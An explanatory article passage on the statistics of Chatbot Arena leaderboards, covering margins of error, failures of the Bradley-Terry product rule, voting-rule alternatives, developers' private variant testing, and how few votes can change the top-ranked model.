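Arena also writes that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but its own table includes a counterexample. The rank spreads of the first and fourth models both include third place, yet their score intervals do not overlap. Comparing the scores directly is safer.

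Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are level, either. In the same table, the intervals for Meta's model (1,511 ± 6) and the seventh model (1,502 ± 5) overlap. The margin of error for the difference between their scores is smaller than the sum of the two margins, because both errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of 6² + 5², or about 8 points. The gap is 9 points, so the lead is just significant at the 5% level, provided someone chose this pair before seeing the results. For the top two models, the gap is 4 points and the margin is about 11, so their order could easily be due to chance.

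### How many votes a lead needs

The number of votes needed to detect a lead depends on the size of the lead. Suppose an analyst tests whether A's win rate differs from 50%, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real. (Statisticians call this 80% power.) The number of decisive votes between the two models is then approximately

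n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 2)² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is A's true win rate, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The number grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting half the lead takes about four times as many votes:

| Gap in points | Win rate of the higher model | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
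| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 1 | 50.1% | about 950,000 |

These figures assume that every vote compares the two models directly and that the analyst decides when to stop collecting votes before seeing any results. Someone who checks a live leaderboard every day and announces the first significant lead will mistake chance for a real lead more than 5% of the time.

Most of Arena's evidence about any two models comes from votes against other opponents, and each of these indirect votes gives less information about the gap between the two than a direct vote would. If A and B never meet and both face opponents of similar strength whose scores are already well established, each needs about twice the number of votes in the table. Detecting a 10-point gap then takes about 19,000 decisive votes in battles involving A and another 19,000 in battles involving B. Many models near the top of the November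 table had that many votes, but the leader had 4,273, including ties.

A statistically significant lead can still be tiny. With a few million direct votes, even a one-point lead would easily be significant, but few people choosing a chatbot would notice it. When there are few votes, even a large lead may not be significant. If A wins 12 of its first 20 votes, the best estimate puts it 70 points ahead, but two equally popular models would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. With so few votes, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the models are equal.

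For this reason, the interval for the gap is more informative than the word "significant". In the example of 57 wins in 100 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 20 points behind to almost 120 points ahead. That range includes zero, but also a lead larger than the gap between the first and 100th models in Arena's table. An interval from 3 to 7 points would show a real lead and rule out a large one.

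### What the margin of error leaves out

All these calculations measure sampling error, the variation that comes from having collected some votes and not others. If voters tend to favour the answer on the left of the screen, or the one with more headings, more votes will narrow the interval around the score but leave the bias in it. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into blind comparisons of two randomly chosen models. Later that year it found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects as part of the Bradley-Terry fit and removes them from the scores. It can do this because it knows which answer was on the left and which company made each model. A preference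 for answers that are confidently wrong is much harder to remove, because nobody has marked which answers those are.

The same change altered the mix of prompts. Since 12 May 2026, the ranking has counted comparisons that begin in a direct chat, which involve longer and harder requests and more programming. A model that is good at programming could gain points even if neither the model nor voters' tastes changed. The interval describes the uncertainty about a score for a given mix of prompts, and someone whose requests differ from that mix may find a different model better.

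The same person can also vote more than once. In the data from January 2024, voters cast an average of 2.7 votes each. Someone who likes short answers probably likes them every time, so her votes carry less information than the same number from different people. An interval that treats all votes as independent will be somewhat too narrow.

Finally, the formula may be wrong. The sandwich estimator gives a sound margin for the best-fitting score, but the best fit can be poor for a particular pair, as it was for A and C in the small example. Daynauth and colleagues note that Arena reported a margin of only about two points either way in their data, and that this did not guarantee how a model would do against opponents it had not met. Two models' scores can therefore have narrow margins and still wrongly predict which one most people would choose.

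## When a single score misstates which model people prefer

Arena can rank two models that voters have never compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, explains that Arena does this by assuming transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. A site with hundreds of models and few direct votes on most pairs needs some assumption like this.

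The Bradley-Terry model requires more than transitive preferences. If A leads B and B leads C, the sizes of those two leads must also determine the size of A's lead over C. For example, if voters prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 2 and B to C by odds of 2 to 1, the formula implies odds of 3 to 1 for A over C, because odds multiply along the chain (the product rule). On Arena's scale, the leads add instead, so A is about 70 points above B, B is about 120 above C, and A is about 190 above C. If voters preferred A to C by only 2 to 1, the majority preferences would still be transitive, but no three scores could reproduce all three odds.

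Votes that break the product rule can do more than distort the odds. They can put the wrong model first.

### How a model can beat every rival and come second

Suppose three models differ mainly in the length of their answers. A is brief, B is fuller and C is very long. Of the voters, 60% like brevity and rank the models A, B, C. The other 40% want detail, though not too much of it, and rank them B, C, A. If voters compare every pair equally often and always follow their own ranking, the win rates are:

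| | against A | against B | against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority of votes against each rival, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Yet B has the higher average win rate, because it wins every vote against C, while A wins only 60% of its votes against C. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to this table puts B 53 points above A and predicts that B will win 58% of the votes between them, but B actually wins 40%. More votes would narrow the margin of error around B's lead but not remove the lead.

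Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry order is always the order of average win rates when every pair is equally likely to be compared. They were studying the training of chatbots on human preferences, which commonly uses the same formula.

This is because, as described earlier, each model's fitted wins add up to its actual wins. If the fit gives B a higher score than A, it also gives B a better chance than A against each of the other models, and a better than even chance against A. When every pair has the same number of votes, B's fitted wins therefore exceed A's, and so do its actual wins. Arena's weighting makes the pairs count about equally, so the result holds approximately for its ranking too, apart from pairs with no votes.

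Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. With 100 voters in the example, A gets two points from each of 60 people, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of those 60 and two from each of the other 40, for a total of 140. C gets 40. Divided by the maximum of 200 points, these totals equal the average win rates of 60%, 70% and 20%.

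A higher Bradley-Terry score shows that a model does better on average against the whole field, and a statistically significant lead is evidence of the same thing. Neither establishes which of two models has the majority of the votes between them, and the majority reading of "better" concerns only those votes.

A company that has to choose one model for all its staff might still reasonably prefer B, because 40% of voters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But knowing that B always beats C doesn't help someone choose between A and B. Without C in the table, A leads B by 60 to 40.

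One person who wants brevity for 60% of her prompts and detail for the rest would produce the same table as a group of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the fitted formula, including who the voter is, what the voter was trying to do and lapses of judgement.

They also give a condition under which the problem disappears. If each model's appeal varies from vote to vote independently of the others, and the variation has the same distribution for every model, then the Bradley-Terry order and the head-to-head majorities both match the order of average appeal. Ordinary noise in the votes therefore doesn't distort the order, but noise with a pattern can, as when a whole group of voters dislikes brevity.

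Counting majorities would not fix every error caused by hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. Poorer users badly need that information, but there are fewer of them, so both an average of the comparisons and a majority count favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison does not record how much the choice matters to the person making it.

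### When the majorities form a cycle

Suppose voters fall into three equal groups. From best to worst, one group ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So whichever model a leaderboard puts first, another model beats it with two thirds of the vote.

In this example, two thirds of voters agree on which model is better in every pair. The Bradley-Terry scores don't show these preferences, because every model has an average win rate of 50% and all three scores are equal. Under the product rule, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1 to 2.

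Cycles do occur in votes from Arena. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked for them because their method of finding the best model at the lowest cost works only if one model beats every other. They looked at seven sets of human comparisons, four of them built from Arena's rankings for text, search, image generation and questions about images. Every set had a model that beat all the others, but in the set on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

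The text comparisons, which covered only five models, contained no cycle. But DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek V3 in direct votes without having a higher average win rate, which is a smaller version of the first example. If one score per model determined the win rates, then whenever A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate over C would be at least as high as A's over B and B's over C. This did not always hold in any of the four Arena sets.

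Some of these irregularities may be due to chance. Gharat and colleagues did not test the observed percentages for sampling error. The cycle they found in image generation has win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%, and distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split takes about 20,000 decisive votes on that pair. The finding that a majority winner always exists is no more certain, for the same reason. The four Arena sets also left out models without a published price.

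### Testing the rule on Arena's votes

The test in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) does allow for chance. It uses log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, which add along a chain of comparisons where odds multiply. If one score per model is enough, the log-odds around any closed loop of models must sum to zero, because the gains and losses in score cancel by the time the loop returns to its first model. In the cycle of three groups, each step contributes the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the loop sums to 2.08.

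Xing started with 57,477 Arena comparisons, dropped the ties and kept the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Xing then measured how much of the variation in the log-odds of one model beating another can't be reproduced by giving each model a single score. This share was 4.2%. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, sampling error alone produced an average share of 2.5%, and the share reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

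One score per model is therefore not quite enough to describe these votes, but the shortfall is small. It was largest for programming prompts, and it remained statistically significant when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. An irregular loop need not be a cycle of majorities, in which most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most of the excess could come from pairs where the scores predict the right winner but the wrong margin.

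Xing's explanation is that voters examine some differences more closely than others. Suppose that anyone who studied the answers carefully would rank model A first, B second and C third. The gap between B and C is obvious, so B wins 88% of the votes against C. A's advantages, such as a correct legal deadline, are easy to overlook, so A wins only 60% of the votes against either rival. The majority prefers the better model in every pair, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%.

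These figures are almost the same as those in the example of brief and full answers, where voters truly disagreed. The votes alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and Xing proves that the same votes are compatible with many combinations of real quality, attention and habit. Xing also acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters can produce irregular loops even when everyone pays attention. If Xing's explanation is right, even the size of A's majority is misleading, because a vote near 50% can hide a large difference that few people noticed. One could still argue that A should come first under either explanation.

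### Why related models are easier to tell apart

The most detailed evidence on where the product rule fails comes from Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted a formula that lets related models have steeper odds:

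log-odds of A over B = k × (A's score − B's score).

For unrelated models, k is 1, as in Bradley-Terry, but the researchers estimated it from the votes when the models were related. A k above 1 means the votes are more lopsided than the gap in scores implies.

With ties dropped, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. All three 95% intervals excluded 1, but the interval for versions rests on only 17 pairs and ran from 1.20 to 1.76.

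The larger version of Meta's Llama 3, 70B, won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller version, 8B. Their results against the same other models imply that it would win only 60.3%. In Arena's points, the direct votes give the larger model a lead of about 105, while the other results give it about 73. With so many votes, sampling error in the direct result cannot explain the difference.

Bakshi and colleagues repeated this comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents, using one set of votes for the direct result and another for the implied one. For unrelated models the two nearly matched, with direct log-odds 0.99 times the implied ones. The ratio was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for different sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for other models from the same company. This check does not depend on the fitted formula, so the formula is unlikely to have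 produced the effect.

The likely reason is that related models share strengths and weaknesses. Suppose two versions of a model both write good letters and bad poems, and an unrelated model does the reverse. When voters compare either version with the unrelated model, their choice depends heavily on whether they asked for a letter or a poem, which moves the win rate towards 50%. The type of prompt gives neither version an advantage over the other, so a small improvement, such as fewer factual slips, decides more of the votes between them.

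Siavash Ameli and colleagues had already built this idea into a formula in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Their model treats each chatbot's performance as varying around an average and divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the difference:

z = (a − b) / √(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B),

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two models tend to do well on the same prompts, their covariance is high, which makes the spread smaller and moves the odds further from even. If every variance is one half and the models are uncorrelated, the square root equals 1 and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With the same variances, a correlation of 0.47 between two models shrinks the square root to about 0.73. This multiplies the log-odds by 1.37, the figure that Bakshi and colleagues found for versions.

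Giving each of 129 models its own variance and each pair a covariance would add 8,385 parameters, so Ameli's team fitted a compressed version that describes the covariances with a few shared factors. Rankings from the variants they tried agreed closely at the top and less well lower down. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the covariance model on votes held out of the fitting, it improved on plain Bradley-Terry by less than 0.02% overall, and it did worse on pairs of models absent from the fitting data. Bakshi's team proposed a correction that adds only six parameters, because it starts from known family relations between models instead of inferring them from votes. It improved predictions by about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better.

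### How far the result depends on ties and on the year

Related models also tie more often. Of the votes between versions of one model, 44% named no winner, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The estimates therefore depend on what an analyst does with ties:

| Treatment of votes without a winner | Versions | Sizes | Same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Plain ties kept, using Davidson's formula | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
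| All kept, using Davidson's formula | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| All counted as half a win each, as on Arena | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which hides much of the effect because it evens out results most for the pairs that tie most often. The figure for versions is the least certain, ranging from 1.19 to 1.43 depending on how ties are counted, but it is above 1 under every rule.

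To see whether newer models behave the same way, the researchers analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. The multipliers were 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for other models from the same company. Together they were statistically significant, but this smaller sample cannot confirm each one separately. The researchers also did not find that a correction learned from the older votes and applied unchanged to the newer ones predicted winners better. The direction of the effect was the same in both periods, but its size in 2026 is unknown.

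Two checks tested whether the effect could come from Arena sampling new models heavily at launch. Giving each model a separate score for every week barely changed the results. Unrelated models launched within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching around the same time is not enough to produce the effect.

Votes between two models also tend to be more lopsided when the models use similar wording. In the 2025 data, once the analysis included similarity of wording, the family labels added almost nothing to predictions of how lopsided the votes were. In the 2024 data, similarity of formatting was a stronger predictor than similarity of wording, and the labels still mattered. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor in both years.

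If near-copies are hard to tell apart, Xing's account implies that limited attention should make votes between them split more evenly. Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite, at least among votes that named a winner. The higher rate of ties suggests that voters often see no difference between related models but tend to agree on which answer is better when they do see one. Arena's votes don't show whether voters agree because each of them compares similar answers more precisely or because their differing tastes don't favor either of two related models.

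The correction hardly changes the published ranking. It moved models by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and it did not reverse the order of any related pair. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores. But in the 2025 data, a version of the correction based on similar wording and formatting moved some models by up to 21 points.

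Neither the stable order nor the corrected formula's success shows that cases like the first example, in which A beats B but has the lower score, are rare. The formula cannot represent such cases. In it, k changes only the size of the higher-scoring model's advantage, so that model is still the favourite in every comparison.

### Voters who want different things

A ranking can agree with the majority on every pair of models and still serve many people badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two invented populations and six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of voters rank the models from *a* down to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, ten equally large groups each have their own ranking. Each pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so Bradley-Terry gives both the same order, from *a* to *f*.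 Any other method that uses only those win rates must also give the same result for both.

Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the population of ten groups, everyone's favourite is among the three. In the divided population, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least. Ranking *f* in the top three would give those users a model they like.

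The researchers turn this into a test. A list of the top *k* models passes if, for every excluded model, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to all *k* models on the list. In the divided population, the top three fail because 40% of users prefer *f* to all three, which is more than the one-third limit.

They applied the test to simulated users whose tastes they modelled on Arena's data. Each of the 20 largest prompt categories had its own cluster of users, whose rankings of 20 leading models varied around that category's Bradley-Terry ranking. When users within a cluster mostly agreed, the lists of the top four and top five models both failed the test. When their rankings varied more, only the top-five list failed, and when they varied a great deal, every list passed. The simulation makes it plausible that Arena's top places leave out a model that a sizeable group would prefer. However, the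 researchers assumed how much users within each cluster agree, so the simulation does not measure real people's preferences.

Their alternative method passed the test at every list length in the simulation, but it would be hard to run on Arena. It needs many more comparisons from each user as the list grows, and the average Arena voter casts only a few votes. It also chooses each new pair based on earlier answers, so it cannot use votes a site has already collected.

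### Ranking by majorities

An analyst who cares about head-to-head majorities can rank the models by them directly. Copeland's method gives a model one point for each rival it beats in direct votes and takes one away for each rival that beats it:

Copeland score of A = rivals that A beats − rivals that beat A.

In the example of brief and full answers, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, so A comes first. The Kemeny-Young method instead ranks the models in the order that agrees with the most votes. With 100 votes per pair, the order A, B, C agrees with 60 + 60 + 100 = 220 votes, while B, A, C agrees with 200. The Kemeny-Young ranking is also the most probable one under certain assumptions about noise, according to *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies both rules to tests by treating each question as a voter. Gao and colleagues use Kemeny-Young to combine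 rankings made by automatic judges.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares the rules by the properties they guarantee. Copeland and Kemeny-Young always put a model first if it beats every other model head to head, but Bradley-Terry does not always do so. All three rank A above B if every voter does. Under all three, adding or removing other models can change the order of A and B, though some ratings are designed to prevent this when the added models are duplicates.

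Copeland scores reflect majority preferences more faithfully than Bradley-Terry scores, but they are less precise because they ignore the size of each majority. A model that wins 50.1% of votes against a rival gets the same point as one that wins 90%. Near the top of Arena's table, where leads are narrow, a few votes could turn a win into a loss under Copeland but would barely change Bradley-Terry scores. Copeland also needs a result for every pair of models, and many pairs on Arena have few votes or none. An analyst could fill the gaps with Bradley-Terry predictions, but that would bring back the assumption that Copeland was meant to avoid.

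Kemeny-Young takes the size of majorities into account. If A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40 and C beats A by 55 to 45, Copeland gives all three models zero, while Kemeny-Young ranks them A, B, C, contradicting only the narrowest majority. Finding the ranking by checking every order soon becomes impossible as models are added, because ten models can be ordered in 3.6 million ways and twenty in more than two quintillion. In the cycle of three equal groups, even Kemeny-Young leaves three orders tied for first place.

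Copeland scores of 12 and 10 don't show how often one model beats the other, and neither does a Kemeny-Young ranking, which contains no scores at all. Anyone deciding whether a lead is large enough to pay for needs the win rates.

The choice of rule changes some rankings more than others, depending on the data. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest between AI agents whose organizers compared several rules. One submission was a leading contender under Copeland and two other majority-based rules. Another came second under one of the other two but sixth under Copeland. The contest used results from simulated social situations instead of human votes, so it shows only that majority-based rules can disagree with one another, mostly about the middle of the ranking.

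### Which uses of the scores hold up

Ranking models by score is good evidence of how they perform on average against the other models on the site. It is good enough for making a shortlist, and when two scores are far apart, a majority will seldom prefer the lower-ranked model. A model that beats every other model head to head has an average win rate above 50%, so a Bradley-Terry ranking can place it below first but cannot place it last.

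When two models' scores are close, the higher score is only weak evidence that most voters prefer that model. The direct votes between the two models provide a check. If those votes clearly favor the lower-scored model, they should override the scores, which estimate that preference only indirectly. If there are too few direct votes to tell, the scores don't establish which model most voters prefer, even if their margins of error are narrow.

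In the 2024 data, the odds implied by two models' scores were accurate on average for unrelated models but too close to even for related ones. When the researchers tested plain scores on votes they had held back, the error for related models was about 9% on the log-odds scale, so the scores would predict a 70% win rate when the true rate was about 71.6%. The error is tiny for nearly level models. For the two Gemini 4 models at the top of Arena's table in November, even the multiplier of 1.37 would raise the leader's expected win rate only from 51.0% to 51.4%.

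The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within about three percentage points. Votes comparing those models with other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, however many the researchers added. The developer should therefore have voters compare the two versions directly.

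An individual user can't work out from the order or the odds which model will suit her. In Haghtalab's divided population, the last-placed model is the favourite of 40% of users, and a user who knows she is in that group would do better to start from the bottom of the table.

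## How sampling, added models and unreliable votes change the ranking

The calculations so far used a fixed set of votes. But Arena decides how often to show each model and which votes to count, and developers decide which models to submit. Any of these choices can change the ranking, even if every model keeps giving the same answers.

### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer about to release a chatbot often has several near-final versions, or variants, each slightly better at different things. Arena lets developers test these variants privately under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly audits this practice and how Arena distributes votes. It covers 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that submits models to Arena. In the last three months for which they could observe private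 tests, the researchers found 27 variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They identified the makers by asking the models, so some attributions may be wrong. Developers could release the variant with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished.

This inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten identical variants with a true score of 1,500, and that each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way. Some variants will score above 1,500 by luck and others below. The company publishes the highest score, which is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 8 points. The expected excess grows with the number of variants, though more and more slowly:

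| Identical variants tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 27 | 10 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

The margin of error beside the winning score doesn't account for this, because Arena computes it as though the company had tested only one model.

The researchers tried a small version of this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

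Arena's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. LMArena also estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the last row of the table.

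The critics' estimates are much larger but inconsistent. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that these figures come from a simulation in which the critics chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. Gains that large are possible only if the variants really differ in quality, in which case much of the gain is real. For example, if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the error from luck has a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten will score about 17 points above the average variant, of which about 14 are a real advantage with Arena's voters and about 3 are luck. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The critics had already argued that a company with many attempts can overtake a company with better models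 and only one attempt. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

New votes gradually reduce the excess in a score that comes from luck. If Arena keeps the test votes and collects an equal number after release, the expected excess halves. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. With a dozen identical variants and 2,000 test votes each, luck would add about 11 points at first and about 5 when LMArena removed the label. By comparison, the two leading models in November 2026 were 7 points apart.

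The critics wanted LMArena to publish every tested variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

Publishing every score would not completely remove the advantage. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied developers who openly submit copies of a model and care only about their highest place. They proved that an extra copy can improve a developer's chance of coming first even when all voters share the same tastes and the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right. The copy gets its own sample of votes, and so another chance to score high by luck. The extra copy also changes the competition every other model faces, but they showed that this effect is small when each pair has many votes.

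Their remedy requires each developer to rank its own models before the scores are final. If the votes put two of a developer's models in the opposite order, both receive the lower of the two scores. Suppose a company ranks copy X above copy Y, and the votes give X 1,495 points and Y 1,507. Both then get 1,495. Had X scored 1,507 and Y 1,495, the scores would stand. In both cases the company's best score is X's score, so submitting Y can't raise it. The rule also improves accuracy when developers rank their models correctly, but it can leave a good model's score too low when they submit variants because they don't know which is better.

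### How often each model appears, and when it leaves

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

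If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, showing a model more often narrows its margin of error without raising its score. It also gives the developer more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. The critics estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. LMArena disputed a related claim that open-source models received only 8.8%, and gave 40.9% as the official figure for open models. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The critics' paper assigns 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, a total of 38.6%. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.

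To test how useful the prompts are, the critics trained three versions of one model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using a language model as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement. LMArena objected that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment still makes it plausible that a developer can improve a model's results on Arena's kind of prompts without making the model better in general.

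Arena also stops showing older models. By the critics' count, 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from comparisons, but the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

Removing a model can change the scores of those that remain, because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left early keeps a score based largely on English prompts, and that score still affects the scores of its former opponents. The critics simulated four models that faced mostly one kind of task and then mostly another, and found that withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order.

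If removals left no chain of comparisons connecting two groups of models, scores could not be compared between the groups. Adding 100 points to every model in one group would fit the votes just as well. The critics demonstrated this danger only in simulation. They recommended retiring equal proportions of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, publishing a full list of removals, and giving priority to pairs whose results are most uncertain.

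There is some evidence from real votes that a model's rank depends on which other models are included. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and deleted the one model whose removal would change the ranking most. Twenty-eight of the other 63 changed rank, one of them by ten places. But the reported change in rank correlation implies that only about 1.5% of the remaining pairs swapped order.

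### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes from the same set was enough to change the leader. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Refitting confirms that the order really changes, but the method may sometimes miss an even smaller set of votes that would also change it.

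The leader and the runner-up were two versions of GPT-4. Both removed votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets carry the most weight because each vote affects the fit in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected result. A loss to an equal opponent differs from the expected result by 0.5, while a loss to an opponent that should win only 10% of the time differs by 0.9. But removing one upset changes the score of a model with thousands of votes by only a fraction of a point, so the two versions must have had almost equal scores.

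Other sets of votes were less sensitive. The table also shows the result when Huang and colleagues ranked models by their margins of error, so that models with overlapping intervals could share first place:

| Set of votes | Total votes | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change who holds or shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
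| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-Bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

For web search, the last number is lower because another model only has to share first place with the leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, is more robust because experts judged the answers. It may also be more robust because it compared only six models, and wide gaps between models are harder to reverse, whoever votes.

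Removing votes at random has much less effect. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the text votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. In each of the other sets, the leader kept first place in all 100.

A lead can have a narrow margin of error and still depend on a small fraction of the votes, because the two measures respond differently to the number of votes. Suppose A wins 502,000 of 1,000,000 decisive votes against B. The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from 50.1% to 50.3%, so the lead is highly significant. But A is only 4,000 votes ahead, and removing 4,000 of its wins, or 0.4% of all votes, would leave the two level. In general, if A's win rate is *p*, then

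fraction of votes to remove = 2*p* − 1,

while

standard error of the win rate ≈ 1 / (2√n),

where n is the number of votes. With four million votes and the same win rate, the interval is half as wide, yet removing 0.4% of the votes still erases the lead. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which introduced the method that Huang and colleagues adapted, makes the general point that this sensitivity can persist in a large dataset even when the statistical model is exactly right. It arises when an effect is small relative to the variation between individual observations.

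Deleting a few chosen votes could reverse any close election, but nobody actually does this, so the possibility is of little concern if the votes are a random sample of the relevant population. Arena's votes are not quite a random sample, because the site filters some of them out and visitors choose whether to vote. If such processes remove slightly more of one model's wins than another's, they could unintentionally reverse a 0.4% lead. The margin of error would not reflect this, because it covers only sampling error.

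Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and reversing votes. In the same Arena text votes, their procedure changed the leader by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Reversal needs the fewest votes because each one takes a win from one model and gives it to another. Huang and colleagues had to remove only two votes, so these counts depend partly on the procedure. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to finish far enough ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average.

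The researchers acknowledge that the same calculation can be used to audit a ranking or to manipulate it. An operator could use it to see how many votes a result depends on, then delay an announcement or collect more comparisons where they would help most. Someone trying to promote a model could use it to make each vote have more effect on the ranking.

### Careless and organised voters

Arena's voters have no particular incentive to vote carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in the public Arena set with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th place to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed in 21st.

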